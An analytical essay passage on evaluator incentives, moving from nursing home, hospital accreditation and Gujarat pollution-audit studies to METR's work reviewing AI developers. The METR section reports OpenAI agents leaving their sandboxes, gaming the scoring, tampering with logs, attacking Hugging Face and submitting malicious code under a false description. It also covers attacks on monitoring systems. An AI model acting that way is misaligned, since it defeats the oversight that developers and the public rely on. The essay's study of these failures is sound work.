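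Gupta and colleagues had data on 1,674 homes that private equity firms had bought and 4.2 million short-stay patients. With ordinary statistical controls, the share of patients who died during the stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points after a buyout. But the homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which hid part of the effect. The researchers therefore used each patient's distance from a private equity home. Patients who live closer are more likely to go there, but distance has almost no relation to how ill they are. With this method, the increase was about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11 percent, which is the headline result. They calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

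The homes cut hours per patient-day by 3 percent for nursing assistants, who help patients move about and keep them clean. They also employed more registered nurses, who handle more of the medical treatment. Mortality rose by about 14 percent among lower-risk patients and 8 percent among the sickest, which is consistent with patients getting less everyday attention. However, Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research on five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of worse care. That research didn't examine deaths.

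Gupta and colleagues compared private equity with other for-profit owners and left out nonprofit homes. Their result supports the part of Glaeser and Shleifer's model in which owners who gain more from savings cut quality more, but it doesn't show that nonprofit homes are safer.

### Hospitals that followed the money

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested whether nonprofit managers care less about money. In 1990 California began making extra payments to hospitals where poor patients accounted for at least 25 percent of costs. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about \$3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients. The payments depended on days of care for patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, so these patients became much more profitable, while uninsured patients still lost hospitals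 money.

Among the 397 hospitals that Duggan studied, nonprofit hospitals responded just as strongly as for-profit ones. They should have responded less if managers who can't keep profits have less reason to pursue them. Both kinds drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from 42 to 29 percent in five years, and both left more of the uninsured to them.

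Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also used the money in much the same way. For every \$100 from the programme, net worth rose by \$85 at the nonprofits and \$100 at the for-profits, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets, and neither kind of hospital spent significantly more on care. Duggan concludes that managers at the nonprofits were no more altruistic than those at the for-profits.

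This is strong evidence against treating nonprofit status as proof of good motives. It is weaker evidence about hidden quality, because California paid for something it could count. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits to do better on the aspects of quality that contracts can't specify, which researchers also find hard to measure. That would make the theory nearly impossible to test, but Chou found a way by comparing residents who had relatives able to monitor their care with residents who didn't.

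Duggan notes that nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer work than most nonprofits. They may therefore behave more like businesses than a donor-funded evaluator such as METR would.

### An accreditor that hospitals pay

Accreditors resemble AI evaluators more closely than hospitals do, because they inspect other organisations and vouch for them. A hospital can receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, only if it passes a state agency's inspection or is accredited by an approved private body. About three quarters of hospitals pay an accreditor. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, has more than 80 percent of this market.

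*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
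| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's standard, and they were in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those with another accreditor.

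Hospital size may still affect the comparison after adjustment, because 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those accredited by the Joint Commission. However, Lam and colleagues point out that better-funded hospitals are probably more likely to seek accreditation, which should have made accreditation look more useful than it is. The similar results could also mean that both kinds of inspection work equally well, since every group was inspected.

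Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV. Of 24 measures, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, and they were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

Defenders of accreditation dispute the choice of measures. In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) argues that researchers should examine the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and counts 135 favourable results among 170 published statistical studies. Lam and colleagues observe that much of the earlier research looked at procedures, many of which the Joint Commission checks, so a hospital could improve them without making patients safer. But a systematic review, *The impact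 of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and none reported overall harm. Accreditation may well do some good, but these studies don't show that the accreditor's nonprofit status contributes to it.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, by Lam and colleagues, examined Medicare admissions to 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around a surprise visit by the Joint Commission. Mortality was lower among patients admitted in the week of the visit and then returned to its previous level. The hospitals could evidently provide safer care and did so while inspectors were present, but the prospect of another visit in 18 to 36 months wasn't enough to sustain it.

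### What nonprofit status changes for an evaluator

In the invented case from earlier sections, an evaluator accepted the \$40,000 cost of diligence if it weighed a dollar of harm to others at least 0.08 times as heavily as a dollar of its own. Suppose the \$40,000 pays for computing and extra staff, and the director of a nonprofit values each dollar the organization saves at 50 cents. The required weight then falls to 0.04, so nonprofit status makes diligence considerably easier to obtain.

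If the \$40,000 instead measures the evaluator's own late evenings and boredom, the necessary weight stays at 0.08, because a researcher at a nonprofit enjoys an evening off as much as anyone else. Glaeser and Shleifer include "lower effort levels" among the ways a nonprofit can use up its profits. Nonprofit status therefore discourages skimping on computing more than it discourages leaving transcripts unread.

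Nonprofits also have fewer outside checks on their managers. *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser, 2002) notes that they have no shareholders or takeover threats and that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside. It argues that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, restrained mainly by the need to compete in outside markets. Staff who effectively run an evaluator will search hard if they care about the mission or their professional standards. If they mostly want interesting projects and publications, nobody inside has much reason to stop them from pursuing those instead.

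A nonprofit has no owners who could lose dividends, but if most of its income comes from one developer, its staff could lose their jobs over a harsh report. The law restricts what a nonprofit does with a surplus, but it doesn't stop the nonprofit from depending on the companies it inspects. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but not those that serve paying customers. On that view, contract failure gives little reason to trust a nonprofit funded by developers' fees.

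Donations can improve quality in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. They assume that nonprofit managers who already have comfortable offices and long holidays gain less from more perks, so an unconditional gift makes them less tempted to cut quality to pay for more. The same gift to a for-profit firm has no effect on quality, because its owner values another dollar of cash as much as before. A gift to a nonprofit improves quality only if its managers already care about quality or their reputation. A nonprofit that relies on gifts also has to keep its donors willing to give.

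## Gujarat's pollution auditors and the fixed fee

Nonprofit status limits what an evaluator can do with its income, but the company under inspection may still choose and pay the evaluator. Economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some factories kept choosing their own auditors, while others had to accept a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee by someone other than the factory.

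### Audits that factories chose and paid for

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. In the ordinary system, a factory hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

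Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the required readings. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (\$800 at the time). Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

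To measure how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to take the same readings at the same places, in visits they called backchecks. For airborne particles from factory boilers, auditors reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit, but in the backchecks only 41 percent were. Auditors put 73 percent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found 19 percent there. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the backcheck readings would have clustered just below the limit too. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 85 percent of readings as legal, and the engineers 56 percent.

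Auditors also reported some very clean factories as barely within the legal limit. A false pass for a dirty factory pleases the client, but making a clean factory look dirtier benefits only an auditor who saves the cost of measuring it. So the auditors were apparently both slanting their reports and skipping work.

In an earlier version under the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) argue that slanting was a larger problem than saving effort. False passes were most common for the pollutants that most often got factories into trouble with the regulator. If auditors had only wanted to save effort, they would have invented mainly the air readings, which cost more to take. The pattern across individual pollutants is better evidence than the comparison of air with water, because in the published figures the gap between auditors and engineers was slightly larger for air (31 points)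 than for water (27).

### The reform and its results

The trial covered 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned an auditor to each of these factories at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

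Engineers also repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of these backchecks. In the first year, they also knew the results would be used for quality control, but the researchers announced no reward or penalty. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

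Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks, so some false reporting continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as legal at factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The auditors had degrees, certificates and a legal duty to report accurately, but whatever professional identity came with these usually wasn't strong enough to make them honest about a client who could replace them.

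Some auditors reported accurately even under the ordinary rules. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms that worked for factories under those rules. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the backchecks found, but the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The estimates ranged from no bias to underreporting by 1.5 standard deviations. Either conscience or reputation could explain why some auditors were accurate. The head of the pollution board said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad, and a relatively clean factory could hire a trusted auditor to show that it had little to hide. Factories with an auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy faced 22 percent fewer costly sanctions than those with one at the 25th. The more accurate auditors also seemed to earn about 12 percent more per audit, but with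 only 17 firms, that difference could be due to chance.

Factories polluted less in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the fall as 28 percent. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its power unless its pollution was many times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary rules enlarge the estimate. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

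### What the timing shows about the fee

The researchers introduced the fixed fee, random assignment and backchecks together, and had too few factories to test each separately. The trial therefore can't show the effect of the fixed fee alone, though some of the timing offers evidence about it.

In the first year, every auditor under the new rules received the same 45,000 rupees, however accurate their readings were. They reported more pollution than the other auditors from the first season on, so a substantial improvement evidently didn't require paying for accuracy. But backchecks had already begun, and auditors might reasonably have expected to lose work, or even their certificates, if the backchecks went badly.

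When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at these factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. It had been falling during the first year, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to factories cleaning up. Some auditors may also have grown laxer once they saw that nothing happened to careless colleagues. The size of the jump depends on the assumption that the decline would otherwise have continued at a steady rate. But in the 2012 version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues made the same adjustment for trends and found that the share of readings reported as legal rose by 7 percentage points in the second year, when more honest reporting should have lowered it. They suspect that a steady trend describes a yes-or-no measure poorly, which is plausible, but the result still makes the evidence for the bonus less secure.

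At the end of the trial, engineers carried out backchecks at factories under the ordinary rules for the first time. Audit firms that had recently been backchecked in this way then reported more accurately at such factories. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, the prospect of being checked improved reports even where the factory still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

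The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. They estimate that an auditor who had taken no readings before would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, sampling and laboratory tests to do the job properly. With a fixed fee and no backchecks, the auditor could keep that money by inventing the readings.

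Even the bonus didn't cover this cost. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, which is 8,500 less than an auditor would save by measuring nothing. If the estimates are right, something else must have made up the difference. Fear of losing future work is the obvious candidate, though a sense of duty could have contributed.

### Changing only who hires the auditor

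Laboratory experiments can separate changes that the trial combined. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire auditors and measured violations of independence directly. Auditors committed fewer violations when investors had this power than when managers did.

*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* describes a related experiment with 81 professional auditors in eastern China. The auditors were more independent when a regulator designated them than when management controlled their appointment.

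Both results support the idea that auditors slant their reports partly to keep the client, and that taking the choice of auditor away from the client helps on its own. But independence means resisting pressure over what to report, and an auditor can do that without looking very hard.

### Removing a bad incentive and supplying a good one

A short calculation shows that a fixed fee removes the auditor's reward for a pleasing report but gives the auditor no reason to do the work. People expect it to do both.

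In the 2012 version, Duflo and colleagues model an auditor who already knows how much a factory pollutes and only has to decide whether to report it. Suppose that finding out also costs the auditor $c$. Let $f$ be the most that the factory would pay for a false pass, which is the fine it would otherwise face. Future work is worth $V$ to an honest auditor and $V+g$ to one known to be lenient. If the regulator catches false reports with probability $q$ and bars the auditor from all future work, honest and diligent work pays only if

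$$q\,(V+g) \;\ge\; f + g + c.$$

A fixed fee from a central pool removes $f$, as long as the factory doesn't pay a bribe. Random assignment removes $g$, because a reputation for leniency no longer brings in clients. Neither affects $c$. Suppose $V$ is 200,000 rupees, $f$ is 60,000 and $g$ is 20,000, all invented numbers, and $c$ is 26,000, the researchers' estimate.

| Arrangement | What the auditor gives up by working honestly | Chance of being caught that makes honest work pay |
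|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses the auditor and sets the pay | 106,000 rupees | 48% |
| Fixed fee, but factory still chooses | 46,000 | 21% |
| Fixed fee and random assignment | 26,000 | 13% |

The new rules make a modest amount of checking much more effective, which is probably why the package worked so well with backchecks of only a fifth of the readings. But there must still be some chance of a check, because without one the condition for an assigned auditor on a fixed fee becomes $0 \ge c$, the same impossible condition as in the theory of hidden effort.

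The trial is therefore much better evidence about slanted reports than about diligence. Auditors had reported some clean factories as barely legal. These errors saved work without helping the client, so they are one of the few signs of effort alone. If the new rules had made auditors measure much more carefully, they should have reported many more very low readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings below three quarters of the limit rose by 4 percentage points. After the researchers adjust for low readings in the backchecks, the difference is 2 points and could be chance. Some auditors must have begun taking readings that they used to invent, or their reports couldn't have matched the backchecks so well. But we can't tell from the trial how much of that extra work was due to the fee.

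In 2015, Gujarat adopted guidelines that require auditors to be randomly assigned and their work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

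### Measuring the chimney again

The backchecks worked because pollution is easy to measure twice. The auditors and engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings gave the client evidence of bad work. Contract theory calls such evidence an informative signal. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that in other settings it generally isn't possible to observe whether auditors' reports are true.

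Some AI evaluations come close to this, because a second team can rerun a fixed set of prompts or replay a claimed attack. The client could also get a signal by planting dangers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the client secretly changes something and checks whether the agent notices. They didn't need to plant changes in Gujarat because pollution varies enough by itself.

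For an open-ended search for a rare danger, though, $q$ is close to zero. If a second evaluator also finds nothing, both may have missed the danger. If the second finds something, the first can say that it used another reasonable method, a defense that isn't available to an auditor who misreported a chimney's emissions.

AI developers could still copy part of the reform by paying into a common pool and letting an outside body assign evaluators at random from those qualified to investigate a given danger. OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on the results already removes $f$ from the contract, but $g$ remains as long as the developer chooses whom to hire next. Learning a developer's systems takes time, so assignments might need to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

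Such a pool would make an evaluator's existing motives more effective, though it would add no new reason to search hard. If nobody can check the work, an evaluator facing the costs in the table would have to value honest and diligent work at 106,000 rupees to resist a client that chooses and pays the evaluator. With a fixed fee and random assignment, 26,000 rupees would be enough.

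## METR, an evaluator funded by donations

In Gujarat, researchers paid the auditors from a central pool so that factories couldn't buy a favorable report. METR has a similar protection because it is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it evaluates. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and split off in 2023. On its website, METR describes its mission as finding and publishing evidence about advanced AI and its risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Nobody pays METR more for a thorough evaluation than for a careless one, so its diligence depends heavily on what its staff care about.

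### Donations, free tokens and redactions

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. UK AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. In late 2025, METR (2025) told prospective donors that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about \$5 million the following year. By August 2026, it had raised around \$71 million in commitments in six months, according to its list of announcements, *Updates*.

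METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies and gifts made at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Developers still give METR free tokens, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed these tokens among METR's conflicting incentives. They probably make METR more diligent in one respect, because if it had to buy tokens, every extra run would leave less money for salaries and it would be tempted to stop early. But its engineers also come to rely on tokens that a developer can take away.

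METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. In October 2026, METR set out an approach to working with AI companies that covers what developers may hide. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but that METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

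METR had no such right when it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Non-disclosure agreements covered that work, and METR later wrote that nobody should consider it an audit or meaningful oversight. METR also didn't have access to the final version of GPT-4.

### Why METR competes with developers for staff

Barnes argued that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models and built the safeguards. To judge such arguments, METR needs people who know the latest research, many of whom could work for a developer instead. She called hiring them the central constraint on METR's work and said "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made this hiring harder.

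Her argument is good, although she made it while asking for money. An evaluator who can't follow a safety argument won't find the gap in it, however much they care. There is also little reason to think that higher salaries would fill METR with people who don't care. The career posters in Zambia attracted more capable health workers who were no less prosocial, and METR can test a researcher's skills at least as well as a Zambian panel could judge an applicant's.

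### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The following month, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract.

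In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days working out how to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the exercises were scored.

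The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. If all three had worked ten hours a day, they would have had nine minutes for each agent, so they had to use AI to read most of the transcripts. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that this used an estimated \$400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits, and that the investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

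One of their footnotes is unusually good evidence of care. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed and had a second AI review the episode, but it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. A less careful team would have printed the first summary, and readers could not have known it was misleading. The same footnote implies that the report could contain other misleading summaries that nobody caught.

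The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the data had gaps, so they returned twice to examine more of it and run further experiments. These extra visits required OpenAI's consent as well as the investigators' effort.

Outsiders can compare the investigation with a standard that METR published four weeks before the report. According to The Decoder's summary of that standard, investigators of a serious incident should ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. The August report covers motives at length. It could cover their origins much less, partly because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and the investigators couldn't run it. OpenAI also defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13. These gaps come from limited access, so they are weak evidence of how hard the team worked.

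OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident at about the same time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) compared the two and found that OpenAI's had one important new fact and mostly confirmed what people already knew, whereas METR's revealed far more. This difference is better evidence of METR's willingness to disclose what it knew than of its effort, because OpenAI's staff may have known everything METR knew and chosen to publish less of it.

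### Agreeing that risk is low, but not with the argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models and argues for its estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

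Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, without altering any conclusion. The published criticism is therefore evidence of Anthropic's tolerance as well as METR's willingness to displease it. The veto right weakens the evidence about METR, because readers can't tell how METR would have behaved if Anthropic had objected.

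The review provides much less evidence about thoroughness. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They ran no experiments of their own. A clever reader could spot many of the weaknesses in such a document within a few days, so a superficial evaluator who didn't fear Anthropic might have published something similar.

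METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May 2026, METR (2026) published original and updated versions of its review of an earlier risk report, with an appendix on how it did the review and how the versions differed. In November it reviewed the section of the August report on automated research, this time with access to extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July. For its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. These disclosures are candid, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

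METR's tests of internal monitoring are better evidence of its effort. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. A developer can reproduce these findings, and an evaluator can't find vulnerabilities just by being outspoken.

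To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator is equally likely to be diligent and candid, candid but superficial, or anxious to please. These three types would have a 90, 80 and 10 percent chance, respectively, of publishing harsh criticism of a weak risk report. They would have an 80, 30 and 10 percent chance of finding and reporting several new flaws in three weeks of attacking a monitoring system.

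| Kind of evaluator | At the start | After harsh criticism | After new flaws as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent and candid | 33% | 50% | 74% |
| Candid but superficial | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| Anxious to please | 33% | 6% | 1% |

The criticism nearly rules out an evaluator who is anxious to please, but it hardly helps to distinguish a diligent evaluator from a superficial one. The new flaws are much better evidence for making that distinction. The ratio of 80 to 30 matters more than the exact numbers, and it would be closer to one if the monitoring were so weak that anyone could have broken it.

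### The critics' case

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the question in the title.

Gyges starts with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants have to meet a stricter standard of independence. An auditor would generally have a conflict if they or their boss had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under that standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

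Gyges also objects that METR is too small. Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Gyges also argues that free tokens are in effect payment, because they are the main product AI companies sell, and traces some of METR's money back to investors in Anthropic. Gyges adds that Anthropic can remove METR if it becomes a nuisance, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

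Two days later, Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR pointed out that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

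METR's reply addresses the question about the board seat, but not the broader complaint that evaluators and developers belong to the same small circle. The developers' answer has some merit because, as Barnes's argument about expertise also implies, the people who best understand frontier models have usually worked with the people who build them. A rule excluding everyone with friends at a developer would leave METR with few people able to do the work.

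Some of Gyges's criticisms are stronger than others. Gyges is right that the comparison with a bank supervisor fails, because METR has no legal power over anyone. METR had said in its early work that it was not acting as an auditor, although Gyges blames it for not correcting Amodei this time. The complaint about METR's size is also strong. Three people investigated 1,200 agents, and one person tested the monitoring at Anthropic. METR can now afford to grow, since \$71 million is about \$2 million for each of its 35 employees, but money alone won't produce experienced investigators quickly.

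The argument about tokens is stronger as a claim that METR depends on the companies it evaluates than as a claim that METR is getting rich. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling the tokens. Anthropic itself says that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates.

Gyges worried most about the social ties, but the reviews that METR published in the following two months are some evidence that friendship would not silence it. They don't rule out subtler effects. An evaluator may criticise a friend's reasoning freely but not check whether the friend is hiding something, because she is slow to suspect it.

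METR's critics also disagree about the direction of its bias. Curi reports that some people distrust evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. METR's website says that humanity could lose control of AI. Staff who believe this have a reason to find danger, even if some of their friends would prefer them not to. As in the earlier comparison of suspicious and impartial evaluators, this makes their reassurances more credible, but their warnings still need checking.

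### What METR's rules protect

METR refuses fees from developers and gifts from their employees, so developers can't pay it for a favorable report. It also has the right to disclose redactions, which makes it harder for developers to change a report quietly. But apart from the free tokens, nothing in METR's arrangements makes careful work, such as reading hundreds of transcripts, less of a burden.

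These rules are most useful for protecting outcome motivation, which weakens when evaluators expect developers to ignore their findings. An evaluator who can publish knows that regulators and other scientists may act even if the developer doesn't, so her work is more likely to matter. Redacting the most informative evidence could therefore reduce her effort as well as the public's knowledge.

METR's own conclusions illustrate a weakness of outcome motivation. That motive alone gives evaluators little reason to search today's models exhaustively if they think the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A lightweight review may then be a sensible use of scarce time, since the next model will probably need the attention more. But if the evaluators are wrong, they will have skipped the work that would have corrected their mistake.

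A person who works out of duty would search anyway, provided she knew what a proper search was. METR has started to write down what one involves, in its standard for investigating incidents and in the appendices on its methods. It also seems to apply some norms to itself. After the Hugging Face incident, METR scanned its own evaluations for agents that had hacked third parties, and METR (2026) reported no evidence of any so far. The same post describes two attacks on METR's own systems, including the theft of a key that gave access to AI models. METR believed that the attackers had obtained no sensitive information, so it could probably have kept the attacks private.

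Rules about money have little effect on professional identity. METR's staff share a building with people from the companies they evaluate, and they may come to see themselves as part of one community of AI researchers. That could still make them careful if the community looks down on sloppy work, but it might also lead them to accept a friend's assurance without checking it.

### How to tell diligence from candour

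METR is already fairly open about how little it sometimes does. For example, after its quick check of Claude Mythos 5, it admitted that it needed more hard tasks. But a lazy evaluator could be just as candid, so someone has to learn what METR missed to tell whether it was diligent.

Outsiders can check some of METR's work using public data. METR is best known for estimating how long a software task AI can complete, and it has published much of the data behind those estimates. *How to game the METR plot* used the data to point out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised the wide margins of error and the shortage of long tasks. It also accused METR of never testing two popular coding tools, but withdrew the accusation because METR had tested them and found no difference. This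 scrutiny revealed both weaknesses and work for which METR hadn't received credit, but outsiders can't check an investigation based on a developer's private transcripts in the same way.

For private work, a second team could attack the same monitoring system without seeing METR's results, and the overlap in their findings could be used to estimate how many flaws METR missed. Suppose METR finds 12 flaws and the second team finds 10. If METR also found 8 of those 10, it has probably found about 80 percent of all the flaws, and there are about 15 in total. If it found only 3 of the 10, it has probably found about 30 percent, and there are about 40. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if both teams test the same version of the system, before the developer fixes anything. It overestimates METR's share if the two teams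 think alike or if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will then tend to find the same ones.

Reviews of risk reports need a different test, because there is no list of flaws to count. If METR agreed in principle, a third party could insert a few serious errors into the internal version of a report, such as a misread experiment or a missing control, and reveal them before METR published. The share METR caught would measure how carefully it reads. It wouldn't show whether METR would notice an experiment the developer never ran, which is probably the more important skill.

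METR could also keep a dated record of its searches, including the leads it dropped and why, and let an outside researcher check a sample against the original transcripts. If the researcher often found something important in the material METR had set aside, METR would look candid but not very thorough. If she rarely did, its clean verdicts would deserve considerably more trust than its published criticism alone would justify.

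## Paid, unpaid and commercial evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Other evaluators besides METR work inside the leading developers. Anthropic pays a large consultancy to evaluate its models, and OpenAI has let in a second nonprofit, a start-up it reportedly considered buying, and a research group with its own product. Most of these are embedded evaluators, meaning their staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Some are nonprofits, and others are commercial testers, for-profit firms that sell testing or related services.

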